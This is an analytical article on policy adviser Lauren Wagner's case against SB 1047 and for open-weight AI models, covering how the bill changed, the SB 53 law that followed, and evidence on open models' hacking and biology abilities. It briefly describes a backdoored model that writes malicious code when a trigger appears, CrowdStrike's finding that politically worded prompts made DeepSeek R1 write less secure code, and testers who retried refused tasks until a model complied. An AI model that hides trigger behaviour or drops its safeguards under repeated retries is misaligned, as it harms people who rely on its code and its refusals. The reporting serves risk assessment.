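# Lauren Wagner's case against restrictive frontier AI rules and for open-source AI

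## Who Lauren Wagner is and what Wagner has published

Lauren Wagner is a US adviser on AI policy and an investor in technology startups. She previously worked at Google and Meta. She now handles policy for the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI systems, and is a nonresident fellow at the Abundance Institute, a policy group that promotes new technologies. In 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models.

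Wagner argues that rules on the people who build AI models burden the wrong people and hold back competition. She says open models, which anyone can download, are easier to test and improve than models that stay on a company's own servers. She considers independent measurement of what AI systems can do a better tool for governments than restrictions on building them. Her argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which usually cost a great deal to train.

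### Career

Wagner came to AI policy through product work. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' biography, the most detailed of several, Wagner led product marketing for Google's voice assistant, Google Assistant, and helped build the community of outside developers who wrote applications for it. None of the biographies gives exact years for this job. It was during the ten years before Meta, which also included work at startups and multinationals, according to the Berggruen Institute's biography.

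At Meta she led product strategy for transparency tools across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The work included giving academics access to the company's data, including for a large study of Facebook's effect on the 2020 US elections, and building tools against misinformation, such as fact-checking and crowdsourced moderation. She had left Meta by the time of her 2022–2023 fellowship at the Berggruen Institute, a research institute where she studied the "trust and safety" industry, which works to protect users of online platforms from harm. During the fellowship she was also a principal at Link Ventures, which invests in early-stage technology companies.

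On a podcast in 2025, Wagner said that at Google and Meta she had watched a few people decide both what the problems were and how to solve them, and she gave this as a reason to prefer open models. According to her biographies, she worked on a voice assistant and social media at those companies, so she was speaking about how large companies handle problems in general, and her experience bears only indirectly on labs that train frontier models.

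Wagner also helped write rules for AI companies before she campaigned against some. As senior adviser to Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that works with startups and their investors, she launched an AI governance framework for more than 100 startups and venture capitalists, according to her Tech Policy Press biography. She probably launched it in 2023 or a little earlier, since the same biography lists her Berggruen fellowship as current. Unlike a state law, a nonprofit's framework binds only the companies that choose to adopt it.

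By mid-2024 Wagner had founded Radium Ventures and was advising the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies that develops shared practices for data and AI. The International Center for Law & Economics lists the business as Radium, a studio for speeding up the adoption of trustworthy AI. In early February 2025 Wagner said she had spent more than six months working with Fortune 100 companies, the hundred largest in the US by revenue, as they decided whether to buy AI systems or build their own. Much of her evidence about what businesses want from open models comes from that work, though she did not name the companies.

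She had joined ARC Prize by then. Mike Knoop, who also co-founded the software company Zapier, and AI researcher François Chollet started the foundation in 2024. It runs a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, that Chollet designed in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation lists Wagner on its team under "Policy & Growth".

Wagner has two other roles with no clear starting date. She is a fellow at the Abundance Institute, a role that Lawfare's biography of her also lists. The Foresight Institute's biography, which accompanies a talk she gave in 2026, connects her work with "reducing regulatory barriers" so that people adopt useful new technologies sooner. Wagner also co-founded and directs the AI-Enabled Policymaking Project, a lab that builds AI tools for policymaking.

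### Interests

Wagner invests her own money in early-stage AI companies in regulated industries, according to her Just Security biography, which describes her as an active angel investor. She is also a scout for Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture firm that opposed SB 1047. A scout looks for promising young companies on a venture firm's behalf, often investing small sums of the firm's money in return for a share of any profit. Only the International Center for Law & Economics mentions the scouting, in an undated biography that gives no start date, so Wagner may or may not have been working with the firm when she wrote against the bill.

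The financial interest is easiest to see with open models. A startup that builds its product on a free model avoids the cost of training one and does not depend on a supplier that might raise its prices. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes this argument itself. Its paper *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* points out that free code makes it much easier to start a company, and venture firms need people to start companies. The paper is evidence of the firm's views, not Wagner's, though Wagner and the firm agree on the main point.

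Meta also had a stake, since it published its Llama models for anyone to download. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, asked in June 2024 whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as The Nation (2024) reported. Wagner no longer worked at Meta by then. She now works at ARC Prize, an independent benchmarking foundation that has asked the federal government to support organisations of its kind. She therefore stands to gain a little from more AI testing as well as from lighter rules on building AI.

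These interests do not make Wagner wrong. Researchers also opposed SB 1047, along with technology companies and investors, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). And who makes the argument does not affect whether a company can examine a downloaded model more thoroughly than one it reaches over the internet. The interests deserve more weight where Wagner reports something outsiders cannot check, such as what unnamed corporate teams told her in private.

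### The published record

Wagner has published few long pieces under her own name. Her main piece on regulation is *California's Effort to Regulate AI Would Stifle Innovation*, an opinion article in The Information, a technology news site. It appeared in mid-2024, after the state Senate passed SB 1047 and before the Assembly voted on it.

Wagner gave her fullest statement on open models in early February 2025 on *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek*, a podcast episode from Just Security, an online journal of law and national security. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as a leading American one. Wagner called herself an "open source maximalist" and gave her reasons. She was answering a host's questions without a script, so her answers are looser than a written argument would be. Most of the discussion of competition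 with China came from the other two guests, Keegan McBride of the University of Oxford and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. Wagner agreed with some of it and did not address the rest, so their arguments cannot simply be attributed to her.

On 12 March 2025 Wagner signed ARC Prize's submission to the White House, *ARC Prize Foundation Response* (2025), which answered a public request for ideas for a national AI plan and recommended that the government make more use of benchmarks. The text is written on behalf of the foundation throughout, but her signature makes it reasonable to assume she supports the recommendations. On 29 July, after the plan came out, the ARC Prize Foundation (2025) published a follow-up that welcomed the plan's support for open-source AI and noted that the plan included all three of the foundation's recommendations. The follow-up appeared in the foundation's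 name, so it can't be assumed to express Wagner's own views.

Wagner also speaks to specialist audiences. In 2026 she gave a talk, *How to Build Trustworthy AI @ Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2026*, at a Foresight Institute gathering. She also helped host a briefing in a House of Representatives office building with an association of congressional staff who follow AI. The ARC Prize Foundation advertised the briefing, which 46 people attended, as a session on what benchmarks show about frontier models and where open-source systems are advancing fastest.

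Wagner also signed a letter, co-wrote a research paper and published short posts online. No Substack, Lawfare article or Abundance Institute essay by her has been found, so an account of her views must rely on the op-ed, the podcast, the ARC Prize submission and these smaller items.

### Open and closed models

The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A computer gives the model a stretch of text with the next word missing, the model predicts that word, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent and often accurate text. Engineers don't choose the weights one by one, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing about how the model will behave. On the podcast, Heim described such a file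 as "just a bunch of numbers", and this is why it is hard to find a flaw in it or something hidden there on purpose.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send in questions and get answers back. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights.

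A dental practice might want software that turns the dentist's rough notes into letters for patients. If it uses a closed model, every note goes to the developer's servers. The practice pays for each use, accepts any changes the developer makes to the model, and has to find a replacement if the developer withdraws it. The practice could instead run an open-weight model on an office computer, so the notes never leave the building, though it would have to pick a small one because the largest need far more hardware than a dentist owns. Wagner made the same point about DeepSeek, whose app had raised fears that personal data would end up with the Chinese government. She told Just Security that people who run the model on their own device do not have to send anything to China.

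The practice can also change its copy of the model. If the letters are too stiff, someone can collect a few hundred old letters that patients liked, pair each with the notes behind it, and continue training the model on those examples alone. The weights shift a little, and the model begins to write in the practice's own manner. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Nobody supervises the changes the dentist makes to the practice's copy. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a paid service, but they keep the altered weights on their servers and decide what kinds of alteration to allow.

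A downloaded model can also behave differently from the same model in its developer's app. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. As Heim understood it, most of the company's censorship happened in the service built around the model, after the model had produced an answer. Someone running the downloaded model at home would avoid that censorship, but not any bias that training had put into the weights.

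Wagner, like most people in the debate, calls such models "open source". In software, the term means that anyone may read, use and change the code. It fits AI less neatly because a model has several components. Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* separates the software used for training, the training data and the weights. The software causes little disagreement, since almost all AI developers already rely on freely available programs. People disagree more about the data, because some definitions of open source would require a developer to release it, while others would require only a description. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in the law review article *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the phrase "open spectrum AI" because systems are free and public to differing degrees. The weights matter most for most of Wagner's arguments, because a company needs them,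 but not the training data, to run and test a model on its own machines.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous fault, it can repair the model on its servers, and every user gets the repaired version at once. It can also block a customer who misuses the model, or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but copies already on other people's computers keep working without any contact with the company. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. Fine-tuning can also serve bad purposes, such as training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

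DeepSeek's release of R1 showed how little control remains once a model's weights are public. Shortly afterward, the company stopped accepting new app users without a Chinese phone number, which Heim took as a sign that it was short of computing power. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could still use them.

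## The case against California's SB 1047 and state-by-state AI laws

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to get AI companies to guard against catastrophes before they trained and released their most powerful models. The bill addressed the development process, as Kohler (2024) explained in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, while other state AI laws mostly address what the systems produce, such as misleading content or discriminatory decisions.

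The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. Legislators rewrote much of it before both houses approved a final version in late August. Wagner criticised the bill in May and again around midyear, and in September she signed a letter asking the governor to veto it. By then the amendments had answered some of her earlier objections.

### How the bill would have worked

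The bill applied to "covered models", which it defined by the number of operations used to train them. An operation is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the threshold was 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing power. Engineers keep getting better results from the same amount of computing, so over time this performance test would have covered models trained with less and less of it.

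In June the California Legislature dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the computing power also cost more than $100 million. In August, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, told listeners that no existing model met the thresholds.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

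The version that the California Legislature passed in August required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how the developer would test for critical harms. The developer had to publish the plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and follow it. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

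The main changes between spring and late summer were these:

| | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance; no minimum cost | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against dangerous capabilities or the harms they could cause | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks |
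| Fine-tuned copies | Derivatives of the original, however much the fine-tuner spent | A new covered model if fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million |
| Shutdown | All copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Only copies the developer controls |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, with yearly certificates under penalty of perjury | The Attorney General, with yearly compliance statements and no perjury clause |

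The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, analysed the August text in *Guide to SB 1047*. By his reading, a first violation that led to harm could cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, and later violations 30%, on top of damages. If a developer had been careless but had not yet caused harm, the state could generally only ask a court to order it to change its behaviour.

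### A legal answer to a research problem

In May 2024 Wagner posted a thread for a working group at Context Fund, an organisation founded by Chris Lengerich, who wrote about the bill from an investor's perspective. She credited the bill with good intent but objected that it used legal liability to solve a complex research problem. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* opens its list of criticisms with the same sentence.

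The bill's April text required developers to identify, before training a model, the tests and results that would "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability. In 2024 AI researchers did not agree on how to show that a model could not help someone make a biological weapon, whereas engineers agree broadly enough on how to build a safe bridge that a court can judge whether a builder was careless. A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may have asked badly, and fine-tuning may bring out abilities that the tester never saw. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher whom Context Fund quoted, called the bill naive about what anyone could do before a model was trained.

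This is a good objection to the April text. It is much weaker against the August version, which required reasonable care and moved specific testing from before training to before release. Courts routinely apply the reasonable care standard to new technologies. Mowshowitz argued that AI developers were already subject to it, since a company whose negligence contributed to a catastrophe would face ruinous lawsuits with or without SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, noted that the bill left developers to design their own safety plans and tests, and called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation", as Kohler reported.

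Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made an argument that still applies to the amended bill. In a comment under the *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, he predicted that companies would guess what a court might call reasonable and then copy one another, because trying a new safety method would be a legal risk. The argument is Chilson's, not Wagner's, although she is now a fellow at the same institute. It applies to negligence law in general. The bill's published safety plans might have led to more copying by showing every company what the others were doing, but they would also have let outsiders point out where the common practice was poor.

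The working group also objected to the proposed Frontier Model Division, which it thought the industry could capture. Lengerich went further in *Alternative to SB 1047*, an April letter to Wiener that he alone signed. He complained that the bill combined a research body, a standards agency and a prosecutor with no separation between them. The August amendments largely met these objections by abolishing the division. They also removed the perjury clause. They kept a board that would approve changes to the computing thresholds, but it could not lower the $100 million minimum.

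### Burdens and competition

Wagner's op-ed in The Information called SB 1047 California's "most sweeping and restrictive" AI bill. Its summary warned that the bill would place burdensome rules on model developers and damage competition. Such rules tend to favour large companies, because a safety plan and an audit cost roughly the same however many customers a company has.

How far the argument applies to SB 1047 depends on the version. The Senate passed a text with no minimum training cost, so a smaller developer could reasonably fear that cheaper training would bring it under the law within a few years. After the $100 million minimum was added, a startup training its own model for $20 million had no obligations under the bill. In its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" and said they broadly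 matched what leading developers already claimed to do. AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies economic development, responded in the same outlet as Wagner with *California's Proposed Regulation Would Strengthen, Not Harm, AI*, which calls it a myth that regulation always endangers innovation.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. Their opposition is some evidence against the idea that it would have protected them from competitors, although a rule can hurt a large company and still hurt its smaller rivals more. Because the bill applied only above a cost floor, the competition argument is stronger when made about startups that build on other companies' models. If SB 1047 had made large developers stop publishing weights, it would have hurt those startups even though it didn't cover them.

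The veto letter makes this argument, warning that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development" and discourage downstream investment and small businesses. Wagner was 27th of the 228 people listed. She also debated the bill on 12 September, at an event announced in Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024). Carnegie did not label the sides, but she almost certainly argued against the bill alongside Ion Stoica, the letter's first signatory.

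### Would it have stifled open source?

Suppose a firm spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, then publishes the weights. A startup downloads them and spends $2 million fine-tuning the model to read medical records. At the same price for computing power, $2 million buys about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifteenth of the August threshold for fine-tuning.

Under the April text, the startup had no safety duties because its version was a derivative model, and those duties fell only on developers of original models. Mowshowitz made the same point at the time in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, saying that if someone built on a large Llama model, Meta was responsible for safety.

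The firm's position was much harder. Unless it qualified for an exemption, it needed a plan that gave reasonable assurance either that its model and any derivatives would not have a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms if they did. A firm that published its weights could hardly give either assurance, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The April text also set no limit on how much another party could spend on modifying the model, so even if a rival had put another $100 million of training into it, the result would still have counted as a derivative of the firm's model. A cautious legal department might well have advised against publishing the weights, so Wagner's side had a strong case in the spring.

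Legislators narrowed this responsibility in stages. In June they stopped treating a model as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than a quarter of the computing power used to train the original. They later replaced the one-quarter threshold with a fixed number of operations, and in August they added the $10 million minimum.

Under the August text, the startup still had no duties, because it had spent too little to count as a developer. The firm had to write its safety plan, test the model, arrange audits and take reasonable care. According to Mowshowitz, it also remained responsible for cheap fine-tunes like the startup's. If the startup's version helped someone cause mass casualties, the Attorney General could argue that the firm had been careless in releasing the original. A first violation would carry a penalty of up to $15 million, plus damages.

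The final wording leaves some doubt about this. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave the startup's model outside both categories. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in June had no such condition, so this was probably a drafting mistake, but a court would have had to settle the meaning.

Opponents also worried about the shutdown rule. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would build on a model that its original developer might have to switch off. The committee replied in its June analysis that developers would have to shut down only models they controlled, and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". But the bill summary in that analysis applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself,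 so the worry had some basis. The August text applied them to both. In the example, the firm would have to be able to stop the copies on its own servers, but the startup's copy could keep running.

Wiener cited the control limit and the $10 million threshold as evidence that he had listened to open-source developers. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that supporters thought the amendments had substantially resolved the open-source worries. Before the last large round of amendments, some critics had still objected to the bill despite earlier changes. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* said that the July text still restricted open source because it made developers prevent downstream modifications. Mozilla and the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face told Wiener on 8 August that they shared the bill's goals but that it needed significant improvement to avoid harming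 open source.

One difference between open and closed models remained. Developers cannot recall published weights, so they would have had to judge the risk of misuse before release and hold the model back if the risk of a catastrophe was unreasonable. This would have restricted open release, but only for very few models and only where the danger was extreme. The letter's prediction that the bill would stifle open-source development therefore looks overstated for the version its signatories wanted vetoed.

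### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and not by how people used them, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. The bill could have exempted a small model making decisions in a hospital while covering a large one doing harmless work. Context Fund had made a similar complaint about less advanced models. Newsom also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which is close to the objection in Wagner's thread.

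Newsom still supported safety requirements for developers. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote in his veto message, which the Assembly committee quoted in its analysis of a later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He then asked a group of experts to study the question. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders.

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the committee's analysis of the final text, those companies must publish a description of how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must follow it. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within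 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million.

SB 53 has no shutdown rule, and legislators removed a planned audit requirement before passing it. It also creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, as Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *What They Are Saying*. In the example above, the firm would publish its reports, plus the longer risk document if its revenue were high enough, and the startup would still have no obligations.

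Wagner's main objections are therefore much weaker against SB 53. The law requires companies to explain what they do about dangers that nobody can yet measure well, and does not make them liable for getting it wrong. The cost of compliance is small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. Anthropic, which backed the bill, said the law would formalise what leading companies already did, according to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. Newsom's complaint about size still applies because the law still selects models by computing power. The objection that each state is writing its own rules also still applies.

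### Fifty sets of rules

Wagner's op-ed opened by noting that state lawmakers had introduced 745 AI bills in the first half of 2024, ten times as many as in all of 2023. Critics of state regulation often call the likely result a patchwork. A developer usually offers the same model nationwide, so if California requires an incident report within 15 days and another state requires one within three, with a different definition of an incident, the developer has to follow both rules. Training a separate model for each state would make no sense, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Developers of open-weight models have even less room to adapt, because they cannot keep a published file out of one state.

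Badly fitting rules can also cause unintended problems. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, joined a coalition against part of a proposed change to another California law, the AI Transparency Act. The change would make developers revoke the licences of users who failed to meet certain obligations. Open-source licences are normally permanent, and programmers rely on that when they build on someone else's work.

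However, the figure of 745 exaggerates the problem because it counts introduced bills, and most bills never become law. Many also had little in common with SB 1047. Kohler's examples of enacted laws include a Utah requirement that AI systems identify themselves to consumers and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. A company can comply with both. The count is better evidence of how quickly legislators had become interested in AI than of how many conflicting duties developers faced.

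The usual remedy is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the risks SB 1047 addressed concerned national security and that the federal government should handle them. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time. The two camps disagree mainly about whether states should fill the gap until a federal law exists, or whether having no rules in the meantime is better than having fifty sets of them.

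In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, with support from companies including OpenAI, according to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The proposal would have blocked state rules without replacing them with national ones. The Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so a law like SB 53 stands unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

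Wagner does not appear to have said publicly whether she favours preemption. Her complaint about the number of state bills is equally consistent with supporting it and with wanting fewer and better state laws.

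## The case for open-weight models: testing, safety research and competition with China

Five months after signing the letter against SB 1047, Wagner explained on the Just Security podcast why she was an "open source maximalist". When the host asked about the risks of releasing open models, she started with how large companies buy AI.

### What a buyer can test

Wagner said companies tend to assume that the biggest labs sell the most trustworthy AI, but when they try to check, they find "kind of a black box". Customers have to trust the lab's demonstration, and the model may change after the sale. Some buyers reason that they could sue a rich supplier, but nobody has really settled who pays when an AI system fails. The internal teams she talked to often preferred open models because they could bring them into their own systems and run any test they liked.

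An insurer that wants a model to sort claims can test a closed one by sending it thousands of old claims and comparing its answers with what staff decided. That would tell the insurer a lot, so calling the model a "black box" is a little strong. But the insurer can't examine the model's internal calculations, and it depends on the developer to keep the tested version available. With a downloaded model, it can keep one version for as long as it likes and repeat its tests whenever its own software changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the same advantage in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights.

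The point about liability supports open models less strongly. A customer of a closed developer at least has a contract and a company to complain to. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence. That licence disclaims all warranties, so if the insurer's downloaded copy wrongly rejects claims, the insurer will probably bear the loss. Uncertain liability is a good reason to test a model thoroughly, and open weights make testing easier, but a company that chooses a free model may also give up its best chance of compensation.

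### What the weights leave hidden

Downloading a model doesn't reveal what went into it. Nobel and colleagues treat the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the records of its performance in use as separate components, and a developer can publish the weights while withholding all three. The insurer could not check, for example, whether the model had learned from biased claims data.

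Lennart Heim raised a harder problem in the same episode of Just Security. He described research in which a leading American company trained a model to write good code normally and malicious code when a particular trigger appeared. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the good code. Heim saw no easy solution beyond extensive testing, a transparent training process and trust in the developer. He said he trusted OpenAI and Anthropic more than the companies releasing open models not to hide such behaviour, but admitted that he couldn't check the closed models at all. His reply therefore weakens Wagner's case for testing but gives a buyer little reason to prefer a closed model.

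In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a related problem in DeepSeek's R1. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model they tested. A second AI model then scored the code for security. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that this AI judge had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

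With no description of the customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43% that CrowdStrike described as "almost 50%". The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers, and among 121 descriptions a few would look bad by chance. But CrowdStrike also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

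R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes it wrote out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined. The researchers were running the raw model without DeepSeek's app, so this censorship came from the weights. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line had given it negative associations with certain names, and that these affected the code it wrote.

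The study helps Wagner's argument, because outsiders found the flaw by running a downloaded model tens of thousands of times. But they had a good idea of where to look, since politics is an obvious thing to test in a Chinese model. The same method would have missed a trigger nobody had thought of.

### More people looking for solutions

Finally, Wagner wanted "as many people thinking about potential solves as possible", rather than having the work concentrated in a few labs or universities. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

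Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), support this with the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The saying describes ordinary software well, because a volunteer can find and correct a faulty line, and the project can send the correction to everyone in the next update. It fits open-weight models less well, because nobody can find a fault by reading a file of weights, and people who have already downloaded the file may never install a better one.

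Outsiders have still done useful work with open models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. R Street Institute reported that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running older open models in parallel. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

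Attackers can use the same models, and they may be quicker than defenders. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The *Open-weight models* page from the research group Epoch AI includes an example from October 2026. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Wagner is probably right that more people will find more solutions, but her conclusion also requires defenders to gain more than attackers do, and she offered no evidence on that.

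### Catastrophic risk "at this point in time"

Wagner acknowledged the worst-case nuclear, biological and cyber risks, but said that for her the advantages of open source were greater than the dangers of publishing weights "at this point in time". She added that it was important to track what new models made possible, and said of existential risk that "there's a lot going on there". Her judgement was about early 2025, and she expected to revisit it. She didn't accuse people who worry about extinction of exaggerating, but she also didn't say what a model would have to be able to do to change her mind.

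Researchers usually approach that question by estimating marginal risk, the danger a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a new model explains a toxin no better than a textbook does, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the explanation looks alarming. Most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

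OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models for such risks in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how much it could help someone with bad intentions. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities already available from open models. These results are good evidence for Wagner's judgement, at least for one model in the year she made it.

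### Whether the judgement still holds

By 2026 the open models were much better at hacking. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards did little to stop the testers. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, they tried again until it complied. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

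Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was more capable still. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence about small, poorly protected businesses, not banks. In a separate test of 41 tasks involving attacks on browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Moonshot has since published K3's weights, as TechInformed's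 *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirmed.

The Chinese lab Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights for safety testing. By late September anyone could download the weights, and Anthropic had published a report calling the model a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in saying this.

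Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models on hacking overall. Such estimates depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If a six- or seven-month lag held, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026. AISI cautioned that its own results could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

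There is less evidence about biology. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models there too, and the model refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Neither result measures how much the model would help an amateur build a working weapon, which takes laboratory skill as well as information.

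Marginal risk also depends on more than capability. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026), Joshua Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed a deterrent to attackers, even though criminals could already use stronger closed models. Anyone who used a closed model for a long attack risked exposing their methods and targets to the company running it. Attackers who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines avoid that risk.

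However, withholding a model could delay an attacker by less than the six-month gap between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates that gap from the time an attacker needs to switch to something else, and nobody has measured this switching time. If a comparable model is already available for download, the attacker might switch the same day, and people with legitimate uses would lose the most.

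Wagner's judgement therefore still looks sound for most open models, including new ones no more dangerous than those people can already download. It looks much weaker for a model that would give unmonitored users a new level of hacking ability. A series of releases could also each pass a marginal-risk test while the total danger kept growing, because once GLM-5.3 is public, the next model like it adds little risk.

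### DeepSeek and the China argument

On the podcast, Wagner was fairly restrained about China. She attributed DeepSeek's success partly to its culture. The company had about 150 people, hired researchers within China, paid them well and gave them almost unlimited computing power. She said its efficiency came partly from real innovation and partly from a continuing trend towards getting more from less computing, so the United States still needed new data centres. She stopped short of calling DeepSeek's R1 model a "Sputnik moment" and called it a "global flashpoint" instead.

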